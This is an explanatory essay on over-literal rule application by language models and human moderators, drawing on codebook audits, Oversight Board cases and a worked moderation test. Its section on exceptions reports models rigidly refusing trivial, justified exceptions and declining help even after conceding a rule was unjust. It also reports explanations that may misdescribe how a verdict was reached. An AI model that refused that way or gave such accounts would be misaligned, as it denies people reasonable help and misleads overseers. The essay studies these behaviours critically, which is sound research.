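Mothilal and colleagues told their models to state a decision first and give reasons afterwards, and Ejaz and colleagues also instructed theirs to answer "True" or "False" before explaining. Each word that a model writes can depend only on the text before it, so reasons written after a verdict can't have produced it. They may accurately describe how the model reached the verdict, or they may be a plausible defence of a decision it reached in some other way.

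Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, but GPT-4o's results in the image study show that the reasoning doesn't always determine it. Asking for the reasoning can also change the answer, so researchers who request an explanation to understand a verdict may get a different verdict. GPT-4o identified 35.4% of the flaws when Yan and colleagues asked for an answer alone, twice as many as when it had to write out its reasoning first.

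A guideline also influences the form of the explanation, so a model given four criteria may report four findings however it reached its judgement. It might read the Mill Street post as a whole, wrongly find it harmless, and then report "no slur, no threat, no call for exclusion, no dehumanising comparison" because the guideline suggests that format. The explanation would make it look as if the model had judged each criterion separately, although it had not. Conversely, a model can react to a single word and then write a thoughtful paragraph about context.

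Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the input and check whether the answer or the explanation changes as it should. Mothilal and colleagues note that edited texts often come out ungrammatical or nonsensical, and that free-form reasons can relate to a text in ways that are hard to edit. They also cite an argument by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that existing tests measure only self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because an explanation can fit the model's other outputs and still misreport what happened inside the model. Mothilal and colleagues add that researchers disagree on how to distinguish the two.

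For over-literal reading, it isn't necessary to reconstruct everything that happened inside the model. It would be enough to know whether the verdict depends on the list or on a failure to understand the hint, and changing the criteria is a more direct test of that than reading an explanation. Suppose the forum owner adds a fifth criterion, "insinuates that a group commits crimes", and also tries it on a harmless post: "The bike shed on Mill Street got a new roof the month the refugee families moved in." Three kinds of model would respond differently:

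| Guideline and post | Model that misses the hint | Model that understands the hint but keeps to the list | Model that links refugees with the new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria, original post | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Five criteria, original post | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Five criteria, post about the roof | Pass | Pass | Flag |

Without the harmless post, the last two models look the same. Writing the accusation into the post, as *SoftHateBench* did, would not distinguish the first two models.

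This test also has a weakness, because the new criterion tells the model to look for insinuations and could lead it to find a hint it had overlooked. Comparing prompts with and without the guideline is less likely to alert the model to the hint. Researchers would also need many such pairs of posts because, as the Spotify prompts showed, a single changed verdict may be due to wording alone. None of the five studies of explanations made this comparison. Hu and Lee came closest when they masked the quoted words, but they changed only the text, not the criteria.

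## Comparisons with people who work from the same guidelines

When a model misses an insinuation, the fault may lie in the model, in the guideline, or in judging by a list of rules. Comparing the model with people who work from the same guideline can help show which. Suppose that 20 people receive only the Mill Street post and the forum's guideline, which lists four criteria. If most of them flag the post and the model doesn't, the fault lies in the model. If most of them don't flag it either, but do so once the forum owner explains that the four criteria are only examples, the guideline was unclear. If they still don't flag it after that explanation, and call it hostile only when the guideline is taken away, checking posts against a list makes them miss the hostility.

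Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree about the same text with how often they would disagree if their labels were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

### What trained coders may know

The political scientist Tom Hunter wrote a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits into four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame, and merely describing. His coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and changes to the codebook. Independent coders who applied the released codebook reached about 0.43.

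Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, quote both figures and suggest that the original coders settled some distinctions through training, discussion or conventions that aren't in the released text. This inference is plausible, but the two groups may also have differed in skill or care, and the figures don't identify any particular convention.

A model that receives only the codebook is in the same position as the independent coders. On the neighbourhood forum, experienced moderators might have agreed at a meeting that "it stopped being safe when they moved in" counts as a call for exclusion. If nobody wrote this down, a new moderator and a model would both lack this rule, and both would look over-literal when scored against the experienced moderators' labels.

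### Telling a defective rule from a model error

Tai and Li developed an audit to find out why a model's answers differ from human labels. They first run the model on a labelled development set and look for the category with clearly the lowest F1, or with the largest gap between precision and recall. A reviewer then reads five of the affected documents, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear, together with the relevant rules, the human label and the model's answer. Each disagreement falls into one of four classes:

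- Model error: the written rule clearly supports the human label, and the model did not apply it correctly.
- Label problem: the written rule supports the model's answer, or similar documents have different labels.
- Repairable defect: the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, and clearer wording would settle the case without changing what the category is meant to cover.
- Substantive issue: only a new criterion could settle the case.

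The researchers rewrite a rule only if its defect is repairable and the same problem recurs in most of the documents they reviewed. They then test the new wording on documents they did not use in the diagnosis or the rewriting.

Suppose experienced moderators have labelled the Mill Street post hostile and the model has cleared it. If the guideline makes clear that the four signs are examples, the model has made an error. If the guideline leaves unclear whether the list is complete, the guideline is defective, and one added sentence would fix it. If the guideline limits removal to those four signs, the model's decision follows the written rule, so the auditor should question the label. Adding insinuation as a fifth ground for removal would then fill a gap in the guideline by changing its substance, and that decision belongs to the forum owner.

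### What the new wording achieved

Tai and Li tried the audit on Hunter's codebook and on one that sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 types of event. Llama 3.3 70B did the coding.

The weakest category in the Pakistan codebook was "Other", and the model most often mistook these reports for assassinations. The definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification added that the label applies when someone finds a body with bullet wounds or other marks of violence. A model that applies this clarification too literally will label many unexplained killings as assassinations, but the codebook's own wording led to that reading. The new version counts such a body as an assassination only if the report indicates that the victim was singled out. Tai and Li also gave "Other" its own conditions, because the original had defined it mainly as whatever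 fit no other category.

Two passages in Hunter's codebook conflicted. One listed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while the other allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Under the new wording, a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular.

The table shows F1 on the held-out data, which comprised 1,045 reports from Pakistan and 321 summit statements.

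| Category | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Pakistan: Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Pakistan: Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Pakistan: average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Summits: Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Summits: Claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Summits: Shifting blame | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Summits: Describing | 0.623 | 0.605 |
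| Summits: average of all four categories | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The revisions helped mainly where Tai and Li intended them to, though the gain for assassination could be due to chance. The model still found only 53% of the "Other" reports. A higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the existing labels more closely. Tai and Li acknowledge that this doesn't prove the new rules are better, and that a stronger test would be to have people apply both versions independently.

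Tai and Li did not rewrite every rule with a poor score. In the development set, the model found only 46% of the reports labelled as government attacks on civilians. On review, nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants had been labelled inconsistently, some as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants. Tai and Li print six such reports, and the model gave all six the same answer. Anyone who looked only at recall would have blamed the model for the inconsistent labels.

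### Where the rules leave a judgement open

Tai and Li repeated the analysis with a second model, Gemma-4 31B, which made many of the same errors as Llama. For example, Llama had put nine reports of assassinations under "Other", and Gemma also misclassified eight of them. This suggests that the shared errors come from the codebook or the labels, although two models trained on similar material could also share a misconception.

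Llama and Gemma made different errors on the summit statements. The codebook does not specify how to recognise that a speaker is claiming credit, for instance whether describing a good outcome the speaker helped bring about is enough. According to Tai and Li, Llama treated such statements as descriptive unless the credit was explicit, while Gemma tended to read credit that a speaker shared with others as credit for the speaker alone. Llama's error closely resembles over-literal reading. It arose from an omission in the codebook, but Gemma used the same codebook and made a different error, so neither the codebook nor the model alone explains Llama's error.

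A clarification that helps one model can also make another perform worse. Tai and Li wrote an extra clarification about shared credit to correct Gemma's error. It raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 on the held-out data but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

Earlier work concentrated more on the models. Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith, whose study of political science codebooks supplied the Pakistan material, found that models may rely on category names or familiar associations instead of the definitions. Tai and Li found some support for this. When they replaced the category names with codes, Llama's F1 for "Other" fell from 0.40 to 0.24, so the model had been relying heavily on the name. With the revised rules, F1 reached 0.42 even without the name, so the written rules also had an effect.

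Halterman and Keith had also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on labelled reports. On the audit's development set, its overall weighted F1 was 0.78, against 0.75 for Llama with the revised codebook, but it scored only 0.23 on "Other", against Llama's 0.57. The comparison favours Llama somewhat, because Tai and Li had used those same reports to find the codebook's defects. Still, training on examples evidently did not make up for the unclear boundaries of "Other".

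### Models and people without training

Tai and Li scored the models against existing labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) instead tested whether models agree with people as closely as people agree with one another, without assuming that anyone's labels are correct. The researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three people answered the questions using the same codebooks.

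Agreement among the people varied so much that the researchers divided the studies into two groups of seven. In the more reliable group, the average alpha was 0.61 among the people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between the people and each of the 12 models other than the oldest, Mistral 7B. In the less reliable group, the average was 0.28 among the people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between the people and each of those 12 models.

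None of the 14 questions concerns hate speech or implied hostility. Most are about topics such as taxes, gun control, fiscal policy or the enforcement of smoking bans. A few depend more on how a text says something, and the human coders' alpha on these ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning, with moral rhetoric at 0.46. These results vary too much to be a safe basis for predicting how well people or models would agree about the Mill Street post.

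The three people were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students, who coded without training or discussion of difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues chose this design so that the people would have no information that the models lacked. They accept that a trained team would probably agree more. The models therefore matched people who were roughly comparable to the independent coders who reached 0.43 with Hunter's codebook, not to the trained coders who reached 0.78.

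The models also had difficulty with the same texts as the people. In the more reliable group, the models gave the same answer as the third person about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five subject specialists for two of the studies. The specialists agreed with one another on 93% of judgements about texts on which the models mostly agreed, but on only 60% where the models were most divided. Disagreement between models may therefore help identify ambiguous texts or rules, but it would not reveal an insinuation that every model misses.

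Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one codebook, with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules themselves and had already coded the same texts, so some of that gain may come from a shared understanding of the task. However, most of the recent models also agreed with the people more than before, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer rules, as two of the eight models in the antisemitism experiment did when the prompt included the IHRA's examples.

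### What a high alpha can hide

A model can agree well with people overall and still miss every post that only insinuates hostility. Suppose a moderator flags 20 of 100 posts, 5 of which only insinuate their hostility, and a model flags only the other 15. They disagree on 5% of the posts. If each had placed the same number of flags at random, they would be expected to disagree on about 29%.

alpha = 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.83

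That is higher than the human coders achieved on all but one of the 14 questions.

Agreement between people and models also doesn't reveal errors that both make, such as clearing the Mill Street post because it matches none of the four criteria.

### The cartoon about Knin

Reviewers at Meta have made errors of this kind with real posts. The Oversight Board hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, and the company must follow its rulings on individual posts. The Board's ruling *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerns an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" that a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. In the video, rats take over the Croatian city of Knin because they want a "pure rat country". A piper from the village of Čavoglave lures them into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after.

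The video never mentions Serbs, but Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb entity until Croatian forces retook it in 1995, when some Serbs fled on tractors, and a well-known anti-Serb song is named after Čavoglave. Facebook users reported the video 397 times. Meta's reviewers, all Croatian speakers, cleared it in about 40 decisions.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it instructs its reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so that their decisions are consistent. The policy banned comparisons between ethnic groups and animals that people regard as inferior, and the reviewers' internal guidelines specifically mentioned vermin. The Board concluded that reviewers had consistently looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Users' comments and reports showed that viewers had understood the allusion, so reviewers in general are unlikely to have missed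 it. However, the decision doesn't include the reviewers' reasons, and some may have missed the allusion or worked too quickly to consider it.

Specialists at Meta also had trouble with the policy. When the Board took up the case, the specialists first decided that the video violated the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter, because they assumed the wording did not cover groups identified only by implication. They later concluded that the wording did cover such groups. The Board agreed that the policy covers implicit references but found its wording unclear on this point. In Tai and Li's terms, this is a repairable defect, since clearer wording would not change what the policy prohibits. The Board recommended such a clarification, and Meta's page on the case, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, lists the recommendation as "implementing in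 part".

Stating that a rule covers implied meaning may not be enough. Meta's separate policy on violence prohibited veiled threats, including those that refer to historical violence, but Meta argued that the video did not break this policy because it lacked "a more overt connection" between the rats and the violent expulsion of Serbs. The Board disagreed because it considered the tractor a clear reference to that expulsion.

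### Curtains that hang themselves

The second case comes from Poland, where a Facebook user posted a picture in April 2023 of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with the captions "Curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning" followed by a heart. The user's profile included the statement "I am a transphobe." The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* explains that the first caption is a pun on hanging curtains and suicide by hanging, and that the second can mean getting rid of unwanted people. The Board read the post as a call for transgender people to kill themselves.

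Eleven users reported the post 12 times, including for hate speech. Meta's automated systems sent only two of the reports to human reviewers, both under the policy on suicide and self-injury. Both reviewers cleared the post, and a third cleared it again on appeal under the same policy.

This division of the work somewhat resembles compartmentalised reasoning. The suicide policy was clearest about content that encourages an individual to commit suicide, and the Board recommended stating explicitly that it also covers groups. The hate speech policy dealt with attacks on groups, but nobody reviewed the post under it. A reviewer had to combine the flag, the pun and the remark about cleaning to recognise the attack. Meta explained that the reviewers had the training and tools to act on violations outside their assigned policy, so they could have done this.

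Meta told the Board that its failure to remove the post was consistent with a strict application of its internal guidelines. The Board took this to mean that the guidelines did not adequately explain how a picture and a caption can together represent a group. It recommended telling reviewers that a flag can stand for people even when the picture contains no human figure. However, Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024), a summary of the January 2024 ruling, reports that the Board found the public policies clear and precise. The problem therefore seems to have been in the narrower instructions that let reviewers apply those policies quickly and uniformly.

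The two cases show that people can miss implied attacks when they apply written rules, but not how often this happens. The Board hears disputed cases, and Meta had conceded both errors before the Board ruled. Unlike a model given one post and one guideline, the reviewers had many posts to get through and may not have looked at the full context of each one.

### When checking features finds more violations

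In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, checking features had the opposite effect and identified more violations than asking people directly whether the code was violated. People who were asked directly could decide that a feature was too slight to matter, but the researchers' automatic rule could not. In the Knin case, reviewers apparently treated an explicit mention of Serbs as a necessary condition, so its absence outweighed anything else they may have noticed in the video.

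Meta's reviewers, however, used the policy itself to decide whether the video violated it, like the people who judged the code directly, and did not tick features. Judging a rule directly therefore does not guarantee an overall reading, because people can do that literally too. Ticking features first would have helped the reviewers only if the list had included the right question, such as whether the animals stood for an ethnic group, which would have directed them to the allusion. If the list had asked only whether the video mentioned an ethnic group, they would have answered "no".

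## Literal rule-following in other tasks

Meta's reviewers applied a policy literally because the company told them to. Language models may also apply rules literally, whatever the subject. If a model is as literal about a shop's returns policy as about a hate speech guideline, over-literal reading is probably part of how models treat written rules in general. If it is literal only about hate speech, the cause is more likely specific to that subject, such as training that makes models wary of hateful text.

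### Flour that costs one cent too much

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested 303 people in the United States and 13 language models on ten scenarios, each combining a simple policy with a case that broke it. In one scenario, you are shopping for a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake and doesn't want to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. Each scenario had six levels of severity, with the flour priced from $10.01 to $25, which made 60 versions in all. The researchers recorded the refusal rate, the share of answers that refused to make an exception.

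Most people made exceptions when the violation was tiny or strict compliance seemed unfair:

- 92.3% bought the flour at $10.01.
- 83.3% would run a red light on an empty road to help someone who had fainted.
- 79.1% gave food stamps at once to a family whose monthly income was $1 over the limit.
- 72.7% accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although the policy required its original condition.

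People's answers also depended on how severe the violation was. While 90.6% refused to deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area, 59.6% agreed when the address was only 0.01 miles outside it.

The models usually refused, however small the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. None of the scenarios involves hateful text, so a tendency to avoid such text can't explain the refusals.

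The method makes the models look somewhat more rigid than they are. DiSorbo and colleagues in effect used greedy decoding for most of them, so only the most probable answer appeared. Suppose 60% of people refuse an exception and a model assigns "no" a probability of 0.6. The model then refuses every time, so its refusal rate is 40 points higher than people's even though its probabilities match their answers. But greedy decoding doesn't explain why "no" was almost always the more probable answer, even for one cent.

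Two kinds of prompt did little to change the answers. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to use an ethical theory, it mostly used the theory to justify refusing. Its consequentialist justification, for example, was that spending the extra cent could upset the friend. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a chain of thought reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

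### Training on answers and on explanations

Fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained separate models for each scenario, using either people's yes-or-no answers alone or those answers followed by explanations. The table shows the average difference between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
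|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

There are good reasons to expect a model to learn more from explanations than from answers alone. A "yes" to flour at $10.01 shows only which answer was right. An explanation such as "It's only a penny more" also shows that the size of the overrun mattered, and the same reasoning applies to a pizza address just outside the delivery area. If moderators label the Mill Street post "hostile", a model trained on the label might learn to flag any complaint that mentions refugees. The explanation "he is blaming them for thefts without saying so" would show it that the hostility lies in the implied accusation. Explanations also give the model more text to learn from,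 since the target answers averaged 18 words and training adjusts the model to predict each word.

Each target answer began with "Yes" or "No", so the trained model also gave its answer before its explanation. The explanations therefore did not work as a chain of thought, and any benefit must come from changes that the training made to the model's parameters.

The results support this reasoning for GPT-4o but not for Gemini, which came slightly closer to people when it learned from the answers alone. DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of plain answers can make up for missing explanations. That may be true of Gemini, but GPT-4o did worse with 303 plain answers per scenario than with 50 explained ones. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, leaving plain answers for four scenarios and explained answers for five. Only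 the explained set included the flour scenario. The study's general conclusion that explanations were critical is therefore too strong.

It is also unclear how much the training changed the way the models treat rules. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the trained models had simply learned to refuse less often. They compared the models' refusal rates with people's under every possible ordering of the severity levels, and the true order gave the best match. The trained models therefore responded to severity, as people did. But a model that already had some sense of severity, and only became readier to say "yes", would also pass this check. As with the reports of antisemitic incidents, it is hard to tell whether the models' threshold changed or their way of reading did.

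### Understanding the case but keeping to the rule

The prompt in the flour scenario states both the limit and the price, so there is nothing to infer. GPT-4o acknowledged that the difference was only one cent but still followed the rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) reports a similar result when users ask for help getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allow a justified exception. Models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule did not deserve obedience, but they still declined to help.

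A model that approves the Mill Street post may have a different problem. It may not detect the accusation against the refugees, in which case it would not apply the guideline. Training a model to make sensible exceptions would not necessarily help it detect an insinuation.

Literal reading also causes opposite errors in the two cases, making a model too strict about the flour and too lenient about the Mill Street post. The refugee mother's post, which quotes a slur to report it, is closer to the flour case because it matches a criterion but a sensible moderator would leave it up. A model that had learned to overlook trivial violations might handle her post better, but it might also leave a faint insinuation unflagged as too slight.

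The counselling dialogues Han and Kim used are more like the Mill Street post, because the model has to infer from a hint that an exception applies. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, followed the literal reading in about 90% of its verdicts, and two Gemini models did so in about half. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English. The clients' hints were the same in both conditions, so misunderstanding them is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, there were only 36 cases, so the 13-point gap amounts to about five of them.

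Models do not apply every rule rigidly. Liao and colleagues found that judge models were more lenient when they saw a full set of rules than when they saw one rule alone. Depending on the judge model, between 64.9% and 78.9% of rules produced significantly different verdicts in the two conditions. Some of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as being warm or concise. The judges also became more lenient about the rule to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Each scenario in the flour study had only one policy, which may have made that policy seem more binding than it would in a long document.

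### Lawyers who score and lawyers who compare

Literal rule-following can also be a problem when models grade written work. A grader may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, or make one overall judgement. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers after being asked for excellent, good or intermediate work in respects such as depth, precision and nuance. 51 lawyers either scored the answers with rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two answers.

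The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order with Spearman's rank correlation. For three levels without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − (Σd²) ÷ 4

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank that the lawyers' judgements gave it. The correct order scores 1, the reverse order scores −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 1 − 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics only 0.150. Comparing was also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7.

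These correlations make the difference look larger than it was for any one lawyer, because Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on a task before ranking the levels. If enough people slightly prefer the better answers, pooling their judgements produces a reliable ranking. Individual comparisons favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

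The answers intended to be better were also longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in a pair was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. If we removed that share of the preference across all the comparisons, the lawyers would favour the better answer about 56% of the time, almost the same as the rubrics. This probably removes too much, because good legal work may need to be longer to cover more.

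When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on each rubric criterion separately, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. This resembles the Mill Street case, where the forum's four criteria may not distinguish an insinuation from a harmless complaint. But the rubrics may not have listed the qualities that the researchers varied, in which case the fault lay in those particular rubrics, as with a guideline gap.

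The pattern also held for GPT-5.4 and seven other models, which recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by using the rubrics. But the lawyers and models who made overall judgements also had a second answer to compare with, so this does not establish that an overall judgement is better than a list. A moderator normally judges one post at a time, without such a comparison.

Direct comparison isn't always better, either. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models assess replies that people had written to hateful messages. Some models agreed more with experts when they scored each reply separately and the researchers inferred their preferences from the scores. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a Cohen's kappa (read in the same way as Fleiss' kappa) of 0.35 with separate scoring,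 compared with 0.25 when it compared the replies directly. However, the researchers also inferred the experts' preferences from separate scores, which may have favoured that method.

### Judging with and without a checklist

Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Anything*, separated the two questions by giving models three kinds of instruction for both scoring and comparing. In the first, the model reasoned freely and gave an overall verdict. In the second, it first applied a general rubric with six qualities: relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness. In the third, it first worked through a checklist written for the particular question. The study covers text, images, video and sound. The table shows how often, in per cent, three of the models agreed with human annotators on the text-only tasks.

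| Model and task | No criteria | General rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, comparing | 52.5 | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, comparing | 49.0 | 62.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, comparing | 43.5 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o, scoring | 37.3 | 46.6 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, scoring | 40.8 | 44.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scoring | 35.0 | 46.9 | 47.2 |

Both the rubric and the checklist helped all three models score single answers. In comparisons, they helped Gemini 1.5 Pro but not the other two. They did the most harm across tasks whose output was an image, a video or a sound, where GPT-4o's agreement on comparisons fell from 52.6% without criteria to 30.3% with the checklist. Pu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to criteria that didn't suit the material, such as the coherence of a sound made to accompany a video. When such criteria didn't distinguish two answers,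 people chose the one they preferred overall, but models often declared a tie.

Scoring one answer resembles moderating one post more than comparing two answers does, so these results give some support to written criteria. But the annotators had considered the same qualities, so some of the better agreement may come from a framework they shared with the model.

The criteria could also cause an error that looks over-literal. One checklist asked whether an image of a gun was free of harmful content. Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the gun as harmful and scored the image too low. This is a false alarm from a surface cue, similar to flagging the baseball player whose name resembles a slur.

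On tasks with text output, the models' ratings of the six qualities tended to follow their overall verdict, while people rated the qualities more independently. A model that writes a separate finding for each criterion may therefore have formed a general impression first. On the other tasks, the models' ratings followed their overall verdict less closely.

### The case for checklists and the qualities nobody listed

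Many researchers nevertheless recommend smaller, more specific criteria. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes CheckEval, a method that splits broad criteria into more specific ones, then varies and filters these to make a checklist. *AutoChecklist* (2026) gives the usual argument for such lists. Each question has a yes-or-no answer that someone can verify, so the grader doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and can't favour an answer because it came first in a pair.

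Separate, weighted criteria can also reveal serious failures that many easy successes could hide in a single grade. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend turning the items of medical rubrics into yes-or-no checks. They describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult cases. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety.

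However, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists do not always improve a model's grading. Even items that had a negative effect often overlapped with items written by people, so it is hard to tell in advance which items will help.

The main objection to a list of criteria is that it lets a grader ignore whatever the list omits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, makes this argument and cites evidence that rubrics improve accuracy on ordinary examples but reduce it on adversarial ones, which are designed to mislead the grader. If the same is true of moderation, criteria could make a model more accurate on openly hostile posts but less accurate on posts written to avoid the listed words.

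Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list does not predict at all. The forum's list, for instance, cannot separate harmless posts from insinuations that score zero on all four criteria. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur, and a fixed list may still work well for most of a forum's posts.

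Results also depend on who writes the rubric. In one experiment that the survey covers, rubrics that a model generated without much care lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark of difficult judgements from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised accuracy by 27% on average. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to list surface features, such as format and length, and leave out requirements that people take for granted. A poor result with a rubric is therefore not always evidence against using rubrics.

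### What developers say about literal instructions

In its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which inferred more of what users intended. OpenAI warns that prompts written for other models may not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 infers unstated rules less strongly. But it also presents this as an advantage, saying that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct the model's behaviour.

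Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) similarly warns that the model is likely to take instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 did, and advises users to reread their standing instructions. A casual "be brief" or "skip the obvious parts" may now have more effect than users intended.

In *Using GPT-6.2*, its guidance for a newer model family, OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and continue, mainly so that it finishes long tasks without unnecessary questions. This advice includes no claim that GPT-6.2 is more or less literal than earlier models.

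The statements about GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 indicate that developers see a trade-off, in which a model that infers more may do what a careless user meant but is harder for a careful user to control. OpenAI deliberately trained at least GPT-4.1 to be more literal, but the flour study suggests that such training is not the only source of rigidity. GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent, even though it was one of the earlier models that, by OpenAI's account, inferred intent more freely.

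Neither company reports a measurement of literalness in these guides, and both describe how a model treats the user's instructions, which is separate from how it reads a post it has to classify. A model could follow the forum's guideline word for word and still recognise that "I'm sure it's a coincidence" is ironic.

The statement about GPT-4.1 is relevant to the DECO labels because they depend on that model's scores. If GPT-4.1 also reads posts literally, the labels are more likely to leave out insinuations, but OpenAI's guide contains no evidence that it reads them this way.

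## Detecting and reducing the problem

When a model approves a hostile post, the forum owner needs to know why before choosing a remedy. Clarifying the guideline won't help if the model missed the implied hostility, and adding background knowledge won't help if it understood the hostility but kept to the guideline's list. Comparing three prompts and then checking with human readers can distinguish the main causes in a working system. The numbers in the next example are invented.

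### A test for a working system

The forum owner collects 50 posts whose hostility is only implied and 200 harmless posts on similar subjects, such as ordinary complaints about bike sheds. The people who pick the hostile posts should know the forum but not the guideline, because otherwise they may leave out posts that the guideline fails to cover. The same model then judges all 250 posts with each of three prompts.

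| Prompt | Implied hostility caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Open question: is this post hostile to people because of their origin? | 32 | 30 |
| Guideline prompt: the same question with the four criteria | 18 | 12 |
| Strict prompt: the open question with a higher threshold | 27 | 12 |

The open question measures what the model can detect without any criteria. The model misses 18 of the 50 posts even then, so the criteria can't have caused those misses. With the guideline, it catches 14 fewer posts but also raises fewer false alarms, so it may have become more cautious rather than more literal.

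The strict prompt measures how many posts the model misses because of caution alone, which would otherwise look like over-literal reading. The model rates from 0 to 100 how sure it is that a post is hostile, and the owner raises the threshold until there are 12 false alarms, as many as with the guideline. The model then catches 27 posts. Caution therefore accounts for 5 of the 14 lost posts (32 − 27), and the criteria account for the other 9 (27 − 18).

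Some of those 9 verdicts may be correct applications of the guideline. To check, the owner mixes the 9 posts with others, so that nobody can guess the expected answer, and gives them to several readers along with the guideline. The readers decide only whether the guideline covers each post, not whether the post is hostile. They find that it doesn't cover 4 of the 9, which reveals gaps in the guideline, but does cover the other 5, which means the model's verdicts on those were misreadings.

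The guideline prompt's 32 misses then divide as follows:

| Cause | Posts | What the owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the hostility even without criteria | 18 | Add background knowledge or examples, or ask for the unstated claim |
| The model is more cautious | 5 | Lower the threshold |
| The guideline does not cover the post | 4 | Decide whether to extend the guideline |
| The model reads the guideline too literally | 5 | Clarify the guideline or change how the model applies it |

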